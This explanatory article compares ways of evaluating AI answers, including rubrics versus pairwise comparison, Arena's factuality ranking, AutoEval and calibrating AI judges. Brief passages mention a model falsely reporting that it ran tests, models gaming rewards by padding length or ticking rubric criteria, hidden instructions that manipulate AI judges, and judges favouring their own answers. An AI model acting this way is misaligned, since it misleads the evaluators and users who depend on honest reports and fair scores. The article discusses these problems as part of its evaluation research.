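correlation = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 4

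The intended order scores 1, an order with two neighboring levels swapped scores 0.5, and a complete reversal scores −1. The table shows averages over the 30 tasks.

Combining judgments magnifies a small advantage, as in Condorcet's theorem. Each pair of levels on each task had about 17 comparisons. If each comparison independently favored the higher level 66.9% of the time, a majority of the 17 would favor it 93% of the time. At the rubrics' rate of 54.2%, the majority would favor it only 64% of the time. The actual shares of correctly ordered pairs were similar, at 91% for comparisons and 57% for rubrics. Pooling therefore widened the gap between the two methods from 13 percentage points to 34.

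The win rate is more relevant to a company that asks one lawyer to choose between two drafts, while the rank correlation is more relevant to a benchmark with many raters. But if a rubric omits the quality that separates two answers, its average scores may rank them in the wrong order no matter how many lawyers apply it.

It probably matters little that the rubric scores were averaged while the comparison votes were fitted with a Bradley-Terry model. Every lawyer judged all three levels, so a strict lawyer lowered all three rubric averages. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the levels by their total wins. Direct comparison also did better on the win rate, which requires neither averaging scores nor fitting a model.

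### How much of the advantage was length?

The excellent answers were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the comparisons.

Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons. They kept each excellent answer but had the model write a new lower-level answer to pair with it. The old lower-level answer had been shorter than the excellent one, and the new one was longer than the excellent one by about the same amount. The excellent answers won 70.3% of the original comparisons but only 43.7% of the new ones.

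If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and nothing else changed, then length added 13.3 points to the excellent answers' original lead, which is half of the 26.7-point drop. That lead was 20.3 points over chance, so 7.0 points remain, and the excellent answers would win 57.0% of comparisons against answers of equal length.

The lawyers who used rubrics reached 54.2% without a correction for length. On these figures, direct comparison loses most of its lead over rubrics. A fair test would also have lawyers use the rubrics to score the lengthened answers, which Yang and colleagues did not do.

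Like Arena's style adjustment, correcting for length may remove some credit for substance, such as exceptions that a shorter legal analysis leaves out. The new rivals may have been better than the old ones as well as longer. The size of the difference in length seemed to matter little in the original comparisons, where lawyers chose the higher-level answer 64.0% of the time when the lengths were closest and 65.7% when they were furthest apart.

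The time saved is also less impressive than it looks, because many of the lawyers must have skimmed. They spent about six minutes on the three comparisons for a typical task, and the three answers totaled roughly 4,500 words, judging from the differences in length. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that comparison may have been faster partly because lawyers relied on shortcuts such as length.

The most experienced lawyers' choices are another reason for doubt. Lawyers with seven years' experience or less chose the higher-level answer in about 74% of comparisons, but those with at least 20 years did so in 56%. Only seven lawyers were that senior, so the difference could be due to chance. But if the excellent answers were better, the most experienced lawyers should have been good at recognizing them.

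### Were the answers and rubrics a fair test?

A model asked for an excellent answer won't necessarily write one. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience thought the differences between levels were realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs. The differences look smaller in the rubric scores. On individual criteria that awarded points, excellent and intermediate answers tied 75% of the time. The excellent answer got more points 14% of the time and fewer 11%. Either the rubrics missed real differences, or the answers differed little in what the rubric writers considered important.

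The instructions also raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but unclear. When Yang and colleagues set the qualities at different levels within an answer, GPT-5.4 still matched the intended order more often by comparing answers (58%) than by scoring them (45%), but no lawyers judged these answers.

All the rubrics came from Harvey, so the results may not apply to rubrics in general. Most criteria in the five rubrics that the researchers examined closely concerned completeness. A rubric with more criteria for depth of reasoning might have separated the levels better. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), five experts compared rubrics for 25 questions that called for long research reports. Rubrics that pooled important points from several reports won 70% of their comparisons, while those written by a language model won 40% and those written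 by people won 28%. The experts did not judge how well the rubrics identified good answers, but the differences show how much the method of writing a rubric can matter.

Yang and colleagues also tested eight AI judges, and all of them had higher win rates with comparisons. For GPT-5.4, the rubrics' deductions explain much of the difference. On average, it gave excellent answers more points than intermediate ones (10.3 vs. 9.4) but also deducted more (3.0 vs. 1.9). Ignoring deductions raised the share of tasks on which GPT-5.4 ranked excellent above intermediate from 37% to 83%, but raised the lawyers' share only from 57% to 63%.

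### Paintings: comparisons for order, ratings for level

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to judge 150 works, 50 each of flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. Five specialists rated every painting in each category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, color, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in that category on the same five dimensions.

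Comparisons gave more consistent orderings than ratings. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparisons scored higher in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and dimension.

Part of the difference may come from the coarse scale, since five possible scores can't fully rank 50 paintings. The specialists also knew the paintings better by the time they compared them.

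The study provides the repeated pairs that were missing from the datasets Ghafouri and colleagues used. Each specialist judged 30 pairs twice and gave the same verdict between 78% and 93% of the time. Cycles in their choices were also rare, appearing in at most 4.5% of any specialist's sets of three paintings.

Comparisons don't show how good the best painting is, so Zhao and colleagues used the ratings to supply an absolute level. For each category and dimension, they took up to two paintings at each of the scores 2, 3 and 4, choosing those on which the specialists' ratings agreed most. They used these paintings as fixed points for turning the ranking into scores:

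score = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^(−(aq + b)))

Here q is the painting's position on the scale derived from comparisons, and a and b take the values that best fit the ratings of the fixed points. Two ways of calculating q produced scores that differed by 0.16 points on average with the fixed points and by 0.28 without them.

The comparisons took about 108 hours of the specialists' time and the ratings about 7. In JudgmentBench, comparison was faster than rubric scoring, but three answers form only three pairs, so each lawyer made as many comparisons as rubric scores. Longer lists need more comparisons per item. At the lawyers' speed, the ten comparisons per item that Kinnear and colleagues recommend would take 19 minutes, as long as four rubric scores.

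### Translation: expertise or error marking?

The best-known evidence for detailed evaluation comes from machine translation. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared translation systems since 2006. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) describes how WMT's judges first rated fluency and adequacy on five-point scales, then ranked several translations at a time. By 2016 they were giving each translation a score from 0 to 100. As the systems improved, judges began to score high-quality human translations below machine output on this scale.

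In 2021, Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators judge such translations with MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). The professionals marked each error and classified it by type and severity, and a formula calculated the score. The human translations scored better, which reversed the conclusion from the crowd's ratings. WMT adopted MQM the same year.

It is tempting to credit the detailed scheme. But professionals had also replaced crowdworkers, and they judged each sentence in its context.

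Song and colleagues changed only the judging method. The same three professional translators judged each Chinese-to-English or English-to-German news translation in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing the better of two, with ties allowed. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, and the last row counts the pairs of systems with a statistically significant difference.

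| | MQM, one at a time | MQM, side by side | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Systems told apart | 6 of 10 pairs | 6 of 10 pairs | 8 of 10 pairs |

Simple comparison favored the same system as MQM in nine of the ten pairs, and the difference in the tenth was not significant. In the pair that compared a human translation with GPT-4's, the professionals significantly preferred the human version both when they marked errors one translation at a time and when they simply chose the better one. They could therefore reach the 2021 conclusion without marking errors, which suggests that expertise and context explain much of that result.

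One pair is weak evidence, and marking errors side by side showed no significant difference between the human translation and GPT-4's. The experiment also had no crowdworkers, so it can't show whether MQM would improve their judgments. The professionals marked errors one translation at a time in 2023 and did the other two tasks in 2024, so their habits may have changed in between.

Seeing two translations together made error marking more consistent. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, professionals marked it in both 68% of the time if they saw the translations side by side, compared with 27% if they saw them separately.

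WMT's current practice combines the two approaches. In 2024 researchers introduced Error Span Annotation (ESA), a simpler version of MQM. Translators mark major and minor errors without classifying them by type, then give a score from 0 to 100. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes MQM and ESA as the de facto gold standards at WMT. WMT (2026) listed showing translators several translations at once among the largest changes planned for that year's evaluation.

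*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this format with professional translators, who judged English-to-Japanese translations by nine systems and one human. Seeing three translations at once instead of one cut the time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. The average difference between two translators' scores fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points. But the translators also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9, so they may have saved some of the time by checking less thoroughly. The human translation rose from fifth place to third.

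### Choosing a method by its purpose

Direct comparison by qualified people is the better default for ranking similar answers. Professional translators produced nearly the same rankings this way as with MQM, and Song and colleagues estimate that direct comparison costs about a third less. The developer should check whether the result holds when the answers are of similar length, because the lawyers' preferences largely did not.

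Rubrics and marked errors have the same diagnostic advantage as the separate scores for speech recordings. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) argues that marking errors is worth the labor because an overall score doesn't show what to improve. Marked errors also give a second translator something specific to check, which a preference doesn't.

Pass-or-fail decisions need an absolute standard. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) concludes that comparison, as currently used, suits leaderboards better than exams. But numerical pass marks can be unreliable too, because scores depend on what else the rater sees. In Zouhar and colleagues' study, where the guidelines described scores of 85 or more as "very good", one system averaged 80.1 when translators saw its work alone and 86.2 when they saw it beside one other translation.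 A developer with a fixed pass mark therefore has to keep the rating procedure fixed too, or rely on binding criteria instead.

The evidence on training signals is less settled. A reward model trained on the lawyers' choices would probably learn to favor longer memos. Yang and colleagues did not train any models on their own data, but they cite one study in which training with checklists worked better for instruction following than training with preference-based reward models.

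*From Relevance to Utility* (2026) reports a test from Yuanbao, a Chinese AI search service, in which a reward model scored two sets of search results. The model agreed with people about which set was better 79.3% of the time when it used a rubric and 68.7% of the time when it didn't. This shows that a rubric can improve scoring, but the test didn't include a model that compared the two sets directly.

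A system in training may also learn to exploit either method, by writing longer answers to win comparisons or by mentioning every rubric criterion without reasoning well about any of them. People can also manipulate AI judges that use rubrics by hiding instructions to the judge inside an answer. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers* cites tests in which these attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time on average.

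## Can several assessment methods be combined in practice?

A long answer may win a comparison but fail a fact check, and an answer that meets every criterion in a rubric may still lose a comparison. A developer who uses several methods can catch faults that one of them would miss, but has to decide how much each method should count. Arena faced this decision in July 2026, when it launched a ranking that combines its visitors' votes with automatic fact checks.

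### How Arena checks facts

In *Factuality in the Arena*, Arena first draws a random sample of its comparisons and splits both answers into atomic claims, statements small enough to check one at a time. It keeps only claims that are objective, unambiguous and verifiable on the web. This includes the US president's age, but not the opinion that the president is doing a good job or details about an invented character in a story.

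Search agents (AI systems that look things up online) then estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena calibrates these estimates using claims that annotators have checked. For example, if only 80% of the claims given a 95% probability were true, calibration would lower a 95% estimate to about 80%.

Arena then averages the probabilities for each answer and turns the difference into a result between 0 (a loss) and 1 (a win):

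factual result for A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(pA − pB) / T))

Here pA and pB are the two averages, and T determines how much a given difference counts. Suppose answer A makes five claims with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.40, and answer B makes two with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.91. The averages are 0.80 and 0.93. If T is 0.06 (an invented value), A gets 0.10 of a win and B gets 0.90, even though A probably contains more true claims.

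Arena sets T so that factual results vary as much as human votes do. Most votes are outright wins or losses, so fairly small differences in truthfulness must count as near-certain wins. If 30% of votes were ties, a typical factual result would have to be about 0.92 to 0.08.

The average also gives every claim equal weight. If an answer to the parent of a feverish child makes ten claims and nine are true, its average is the same whether the false one recommends a dangerous dose or gives the wrong year for the drug's invention.

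Some answers make no checkable claims at all, and Arena has separate rules for them.

| Which answers make checkable claims | Factual result |
|---|---|
| Both | The formula above |
| One, and its claims are true overall | Tie |
| One, and its claims are false overall | Loss for the answer that made them |
| Neither | None; only the human vote counts |

Under these rules, an answer without checkable claims cannot lose on facts. Suppose a model refuses every request, and its opponents' claims are false overall in 10% of the comparisons where they make any. The model would tie 90% of those comparisons and win 10%, for an average result of 0.55. Arena relies on human votes to keep such a model from ranking highly.

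### Putting votes and facts into one score

Arena fits one set of Bradley-Terry scores to both kinds of result by minimizing a composite loss:

total loss = (1 − w) × vote loss + w × factual loss + a small penalty

Each loss measures how badly the scores predict one kind of result, and the small penalty discourages extreme scores. The factuality weight, w, is 25% by default. At 0% the ranking depends only on votes, and at 100% it depends only on factuality.

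The effect is easiest to see with two models. Suppose A wins 55% of the votes against B but has an average factual result of 0.30. If both losses are averages per comparison, and the small penalty is negligible, the fitted chance that A beats B is:

0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.4875

A leads by 35 points on votes alone but trails by 9 once factual results are included. If factual results have a weight of 25%, a model loses its lead when its factual result falls below one-half by more than three times the amount by which its vote share exceeds one-half. In Arena's text ranking in November 2026, the first-place model led the tenth by 26 points. An average factual result below about 0.39 would erase a lead of that size.

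Arena chose the 25% weight itself. According to its *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), this weight is enough to keep unfactual models from scoring high while respecting "nuances of human preference". Arena also calls the fact checking "very pedantic" and says people would often prefer a long answer that is 90% true to a very short one that is entirely true. These are sensible reasons for a weight well below 100%, but they don't favor 25% over 15% or 40%, and the choice depends on values, as it does in any composite score.

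Visitors to Arena can turn on the factuality ranking, but they can't change its 25% weight. Arena also has charts that show how each model's score changes as the weight goes from 0% to 100%. Those charts are more useful than the 25% ranking to someone who needs legal research or someone who mostly wants help with fiction.

### How the rankings moved

By launch, Arena had labeled more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text comparisons and 40,000 comparisons between models with web search. At three minutes per claim, a person would need 100,000 hours to do the same work. Text answers contained an average of 5 claims, and search answers nearly 10. The checkers judged 87% of claims in text answers and 89% in search answers to be true.

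Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Most open models also fell, but Mistral Medium 3.5 did not.

At nearly every company, newer models did better with voters, but only OpenAI's flagship models also improved steadily in factual accuracy. Google's most factually accurate models were still the Gemini 2.5 series, released in 2025. Gains with voters therefore don't always come with gains in accuracy. Accuracy also varied by subject, with mathematics among the strongest and legal and government questions the weakest.

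Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference and factuality scores, and concluded that the two signals are largely independent and that a ranking needs both. The conclusion is reasonable, but a weak correlation doesn't establish it, because a fact checker that assigned probabilities at random would also produce scores almost unrelated to people's votes. Evidence that the checker measures factuality has to come from how well it distinguishes true claims from false ones.

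### What errors in the checker would do

Errors that affect all models equally make the differences between models look smaller. Suppose 90% of model A's claims and 80% of model B's are true, and the checker rejects 10% of true claims and accepts 20% of false ones. It would judge 83% of A's claims and 76% of B's to be true. The gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to 7, but A would stay ahead.

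Errors that affect models differently can reverse their ranking. If A writes about more obscure subjects and the checker rejects 20% of its true claims, A's figure falls to 74% and B moves ahead. Checking 2 million claims would reduce chance errors but not this bias.

Calibration doesn't rule out such errors either, because the probabilities can be right on average but too low for one model's claims and too high for another's. A reader would need the checker's error rates for each model and subject, measured on claims not used for calibration, to judge the ranking.

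The checker also cannot catch some falsehoods. Arena gives the example of a model that reports "I ran all tests and they passed" when it ran none. No website can confirm or refute that claim, so the model loses no factuality points for inventing its own actions.

Even so, a direct check deals with falsehoods better than Arena's style adjustment does. The adjustment removes credit for length and layout whether or not an answer is wrong, while the factuality ranking penalizes the errors themselves. Someone who doubts a factuality result can look up the claim.

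### A reward model that votes

On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which ranks a new model before people have had time to vote on it. AutoEval uses votes from a reward model that Arena trained on millions of human comparisons.

Arena has the new model answer real prompts from its site that other models have already answered. The reward model scores each answer, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two answers' scores into a partial vote, such as 0.7 of a win. Arena then combines these votes with the human votes on other models. A ranking takes less than an hour, and Arena labels the score "AutoEval" until enough people have voted.

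To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rank models released later. The rank correlation with the human-vote ranking was above 0.98. Such correlations are easy to achieve when many of the models are far apart, so the results for close pairs are more informative. Across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two more than 90% of the time when their scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. With a 10-point gap, the higher-scoring model wins only about 51% of votes, so AutoEval seems to be a good substitute for the crowd's ranking.

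But AutoEval does not provide an independent check on the votes. If voters reward length or prefer the wrong answer to a tax calculation, a reward model that predicts their votes well will make the same mistakes. The more closely its scores match the votes, the less useful they are for finding faults in the votes.

Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist promising models from a large pool before a full evaluation with human voters. This would save developers time, but it would also make it easier to test many versions and publish the one Arena's voters like best, a practice that Singh and colleagues had criticized.

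### Adding rubrics and working tests

Arena has also combined methods in training. In October 2026, Arena reported training image generators with a mixture of rewards from 5 million votes and from written rubrics. Training on this mixture moved FLUX.2-dev to second place on Arena's live image leaderboard and Ideogram 4 past every publicly listed open-source model.

The two rewards complement each other in principle. A voter may like the lighting in a picture and overlook that it shows four cups instead of the three in the prompt, whereas a rubric can require three. But the leaderboard ranks models by the votes of Arena's visitors, and similar votes were part of the training. A high rank is good evidence that the images please those visitors and weaker evidence that they follow prompts more closely. Comparing the models with versions trained on votes alone would show what the rubrics contributed.

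Some outputs, such as software, can be tested more directly. In a method that Arena calls Interaction-as-a-Judge, an AI agent uses an application, clicking its buttons and filling in its forms. In November 2026, Arena reported that training with a reward based only on such interaction raised a model's score by 50 Arena points, enough to win about 57% of votes against its earlier version. Because the model wasn't trained on Arena's scores, this gain is better evidence of improvement than a gain in the training reward would be.

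### Judges that favor their own answers

An AI judge used as one of several methods can add its own bias. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than humans choose those answers. The 70% is a relative increase, so if people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, a judge built on that model would choose them in about 68%.

A judge might prefer its own answer because the answer is better, and it may notice errors that voters miss. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined this with questions whose answers can be checked objectively. Much of the self-preference was justified, since stronger models did give better answers. It was harmful when the judge preferred its own answer and that answer was wrong. A developer most needs the judge in those cases, but a model that makes a mistake when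 answering is likely to miss it when judging.

The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different company than the model being evaluated. A different model from the same company may not be enough, since judges may also give related models higher scores, according to Google guidance reported by Lagonsin (2026) in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Google also warns that judges can favor longer answers, react to the order of the options and give too much weight to grammar and formatting.

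Arena has a commercial interest in much of this research. Its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*. Arena credits this growth to its users, who had cast more than 82 million votes. Evidence that AI judges are biased makes human votes more valuable, and so does Arena's finding that its own reward model predicts people's preferences 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Arena's most likely customers are also the developers whose models it ranks. The findings may still be right, and other researchers have found self-preference too, but outsiders should repeat the AutoEval and fact-checking tests on data that Arena didn't select.

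### The multitrait-multimethod test

Before combining several scores, a developer needs to know whether each one reflects the quality it is named after or the method that produced it. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published a test for this in 1959. It requires measuring at least two qualities, which they called traits, with at least two methods, and comparing the correlations.

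Suppose experts and one AI judge both score the same 100 answers for accuracy and clarity, with these invented results:

| | Expert accuracy | Expert clarity | AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert clarity | 0.4 | | |
| AI accuracy | 0.5 | 0.3 | |
| AI clarity | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The experts' scores should correlate with the judge's when both rate the same quality. Here the correlation is 0.5 for both accuracy and clarity, which is moderate support for the scores. These correlations should also be higher than those between one method's accuracy scores and the other's clarity scores, which are 0.3.

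The judge fails the remaining comparison because its accuracy scores correlate more strongly with its own clarity scores (0.8) than with the experts' accuracy scores (0.5). The experts' accuracy and clarity scores correlate at only 0.4, so any tendency for accurate answers to be clear is unlikely to fully explain the judge's 0.8. The judge's scores probably show a halo effect, in which one overall impression shapes both scores, so averaging them would count that impression twice.

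Unreliable scores can produce the same pattern, because random error lowers correlations. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates what it would be without that error. If the experts' accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.6 and each of the judge's scores has 0.9, the 0.5 becomes 0.68 and the 0.8 becomes 0.89, so the judge still fails. If the experts' reliability were only 0.4, the 0.5 would become 0.83, and the gap would be too small to support a firm conclusion. To estimate the experts' reliability, the developer therefore needs two experts to score at least some of the same answers.

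A hundred answers are enough to detect a large problem. With that many, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.63, well below 0.8.

The test also shows why Arena's weak correlation is hard to interpret. Preference and factuality are different qualities, and Arena measures them with different methods, so their correlation should be among the lowest in such a table even if both measures are excellent. It would be more useful to correlate the search agents' factuality scores with those of human fact-checkers on the same answers.

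Two AI judges don't necessarily count as two methods. If they were trained on similar data and both reward fluent prose, their accuracy scores will agree because of that shared bias, whether or not the scores are correct. Correlation also doesn't measure how strict a judge is. A judge that scored every answer exactly two points higher than the experts did would correlate perfectly with them and still pass answers they would fail.

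### Calibrating AI judges with human labels

The usual way to correct an AI judge is to have people judge a random sample of the same items. Suppose a judge prefers model A to model B in 62% of 20,000 comparisons. People judge 1,000 of them and prefer A in 54%, while the judge prefers A in 61% of that sample. The developer can then adjust the overall figure:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all items + (people's rate − judge's rate on the shared items)

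This gives 62% + (54% − 61%), or 55%. The correction removes the judge's average bias towards A, but a mediocre judge saves little human work. If the judge agrees with people 75% of the time and each model wins about half the comparisons, 1,000 human labels combined as efficiently as possible with unlimited AI verdicts are only as informative about the win rate as 1,333 human labels alone. At 90% agreement, they are as informative as about 2,800.

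Reducing a judge's biases before using it can help. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested nine ways of doing this on five judge models, all now fairly old. The best combination raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the reference verdicts by 11.5 percentage points. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the highest agreement, 71.0%, at about a tenth of a cent per evaluation. Style influenced the verdicts much more than the order of the answers did, mostly because judges favored formatted text over plain prose. Several judges preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones, so a correction that suits one judge may make another worse.

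The human labels have to come from the people whose standard matters. Jha's AI judges agreed with crowdworkers more than with experts, so calibrating a judge on crowdworkers' votes might bring it no closer to the experts. The labels also have to be recent, because both voters' standards and the models they judge change over time.

People's votes are by definition the standard for what people prefer, but not for what is true. Arena argues that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts. If so, calibrating a fact checker on hurried human labels could make it worse, so annotators need sources and enough time to use them.

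Written criteria are a similar case. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models and 165 crowdworkers, and also coded the texts themselves. They are Ph.D. students trained in political science, but not experts on all 14 studies. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, and more often than the crowdworkers did. Models also disagreed with each other more on texts that divided the researchers. Clearer instructions raised agreement among people and between people and models.

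They conclude that a developer shouldn't assume the human is right whenever a person and a model disagree. They recommend first coding a small random sample by hand to improve the instructions, then using disagreement between models to choose more texts for people to review. Finding ambiguous items this way takes little effort, but the tasks were yes-or-no classifications, and the method may not work the same way for judging which of two essays is better. Items on which all the models agree also need spot checks, since the models may share a mistake.

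### A design and its cost

Consider a developer who wants to compare a new chatbot with the current one on 1,000 prompts. A workable plan could have four parts.

The developer starts with broad comparisons. Three raters independently judge each pair of answers, shown in random order, and can choose a tie or "both are bad". The developer keeps every vote. Single votes on 3,000 prompts would give a better estimate of the overall preference for the same effort, but three votes per pair show which pairs divide raters.

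Two experts then check 100 of the pairs against a rubric, without seeing the votes or each other's scores. About half of these pairs should be chosen at random, because only a random sample can show how often the crowd is wrong overall. The other half can be pairs on which the raters or the AI judges disagreed. If the experts find that the crowd chose badly on 15% of 50 random pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the audit can reveal a serious problem but can't measure a small one.

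Automatic checks can handle anything with a verifiable answer. A program can run code and recalculate sums, and search agents can check factual claims. At five claims per answer, the 1,000 pairs would contain about 10,000 claims. A person should verify perhaps 200 of them to test the checker. If 87% of claims are true, a random 200 would include only about 26 false ones, too few to measure how often the checker marks a false claim as true. The developer should therefore add extra claims that the checker flagged as doubtful, and allow for this oversampling when calculating its error rates.

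Finally, the developer uses some of the human labels to calibrate an AI judge and the rest to test it. The judge can then evaluate responses to other prompts or from later versions of the chatbot.

| Part | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Broad comparisons | 1,000 items × 3 raters × 4 minutes | 200 |
| Expert audit | 100 items × 2 experts × 10 minutes | 33 |
| Writing the rubrics | 100 prompts × 15 minutes | 25 |
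| Testing the fact checker | 200 claims × 3 minutes | 10 |

The experts' audit adds only a sixth to the raters' 200 hours, but if raters earn $20 an hour and experts $120, it costs as much as the raters' comparisons, $4,000. An AI judge could compare 20,000 pairs in both orders for about $40 at Soumik's price of a tenth of a cent per comparison, so nearly all of the budget goes to people.

The times are assumptions. They are about twice what the lawyers in JudgmentBench took, but long documents could need even more. A developer who can't carry out the full plan should reduce the broad comparisons before cutting the audit. Halving the comparisons to 500 saves 100 hours and widens the margin of error on the win rate by about 40%, whereas dropping the audit saves 33 hours and removes the only check on whether the crowd's choices were good.

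### When to report the methods separately

Combining results makes sense when the methods measure the same quality and make different mistakes. For example, if two experts independently check the same dose, averaging their results should cancel some of their errors.

If voters prefer the new chatbot but the fact checks favor the old one, the developer should publish both results, because they measure different things. A single score could make the chatbots look equal when one is more pleasant and the other more accurate. The developer can test how much a combined score depends on the weight given to facts. In the earlier example, where A won 55% of the votes but had a factual result of 0.30, A leads if facts count for less than 20% of the score and B leads if they count for more. Few people could defend 25% over 15% confidently enough to declare a winner, so a combined ranking of those two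 models would mostly reflect the choice of weight.

The average should also exclude binding criteria, such as a safe dose, and any method that has failed the multitrait-multimethod test or has unknown error rates. The developer can publish such a method's results as provisional, as Arena does with AutoEval scores, but shouldn't let them change the main ranking.

The methods may also conflict on only one subject. If people and the fact checker agree on everything except legal questions, the developer should report the results for legal questions separately and have experts review them before deciding which method is wrong.

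Combining methods is harder in training, which usually needs a single reward. A developer can set the reward weights in advance, reject answers that fail a required check, and record each component's score during training. If the combined reward rises while the factual score falls, the model is gaining approval but losing accuracy, and the developer can stop training and change the reward weights.

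## What should be done with disagreement that remains?

Fact checks, clearer criteria and added context settle many disputes between raters, but some people will still want different answers. A developer can't learn from better measurement whose wishes a model should follow. Researchers have proposed at least seven responses, which differ in how they handle the remaining disagreement and in what they require.

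| Response | How it works | Data needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the distribution | Report how many raters chose each answer | Every individual vote | Very little, but someone still has to pick an answer |
| Report results by group | Give separate results for, say, each age group | Votes and raters' traits | Many more raters |
| Choose a jury | Predict how a chosen panel would vote | Many labels from each rater, and their traits | A model of every rater, and a defensible choice of seats |
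| Protect the worst-off group | Train the model to serve its worst-served group better | Several votes from each rater | One reward model per group |
| Represent views in proportion | Give each answer about as often as people favor it | Pairwise votes | Users often get an answer they dislike |
| Maximal lottery | Randomize only when no answer beats all the others | Pairwise votes | Little protection for minorities |
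| Personalize | Give different users different answers | Information about each user | Privacy, storage and harder audits |

### Sixty percent against forty

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives the example of a public in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with nuanced caveats. The split doesn't show how much each style is worth to anyone, so suppose people benefit as follows, on a scale from 0 to 10:

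| | Direct answer | Answer with caveats |
|---|---|---|
| The 60% who prefer direct answers | 10 | 6 |
| The 40% who prefer caveats | 2 | 10 |

These invented numbers assume that a point is worth the same to both groups. The possible rules then produce these results:

| Rule | Share of direct answers | Benefit to the 60% | Benefit to the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority choice | 100% | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
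| Highest average from a single style | 0% | 6 | 10 | 7.6 |
| Worst-off protection | 33% | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Proportional choice | 60% | 8.4 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Perfect personalization | Depends on the user | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If a share p of the answers is direct, the majority gets 6 + 4p on average and the minority gets 10 − 8p. Worst-off protection sets p to one third, where the two averages are equal. If the model had to use one style all the time, it would use caveats under this rule, because the worse-served group would then get 6 instead of 2.

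Majority choice has the lowest average here because the minority loses more from direct answers than the majority loses from caveats. If the minority's score for direct answers were 8 instead of 2, the vote would still be 60 to 40, but majority choice would average 9.2 and always giving caveats would average only 7.6. Proportional choice gives fewer people the style they prefer than majority choice does, 52% (0.6² + 0.4²) instead of 60%, even though it sounds fairer.

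A developer should also look for a better answer before choosing a rule. For example, a direct answer followed by one short caveat would beat every result in the table except perfect personalization if both groups gave it an 8.

### Showing the split and choosing a jury

Publishing every vote is the easiest response, and it lets other people apply a different rule to the same data. A later update to HelpSteer2 did this. Reward models that predict a distribution of scores can also estimate the split for new answers. But Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, point out that a decision-maker needs to know who disagrees and why, as well as how many. For example, a 60–40 split on whether a comment is abusive means something different if the 40% are the people it insults.

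Results by group provide some of this information, but they require large samples. A percentage based on 100 raters has a margin of error of about 10 points, so reaching that precision for each of 20 separate groups takes 2,000 raters. Group averages also hide disagreement within each group.

In jury learning, a method from Gordon and colleagues, the developer explicitly chooses whose judgments count. The system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new comment. The developer specifies a jury, such as six men and six women split evenly between four ethnic groups. The system picks raters who fit that description, predicts their labels, repeats this with other matching raters, and combines the results. The jury can change with the subject, so that a comment about religion goes to jurors of different faiths.

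In one study, 18 moderators of online communities chose juries for detecting toxic comments. The share of non-white members on these juries was 2.9 times that among the raters in the original dataset, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. Some of those changes may come from better prediction rather than different jurors, since the system predicted jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

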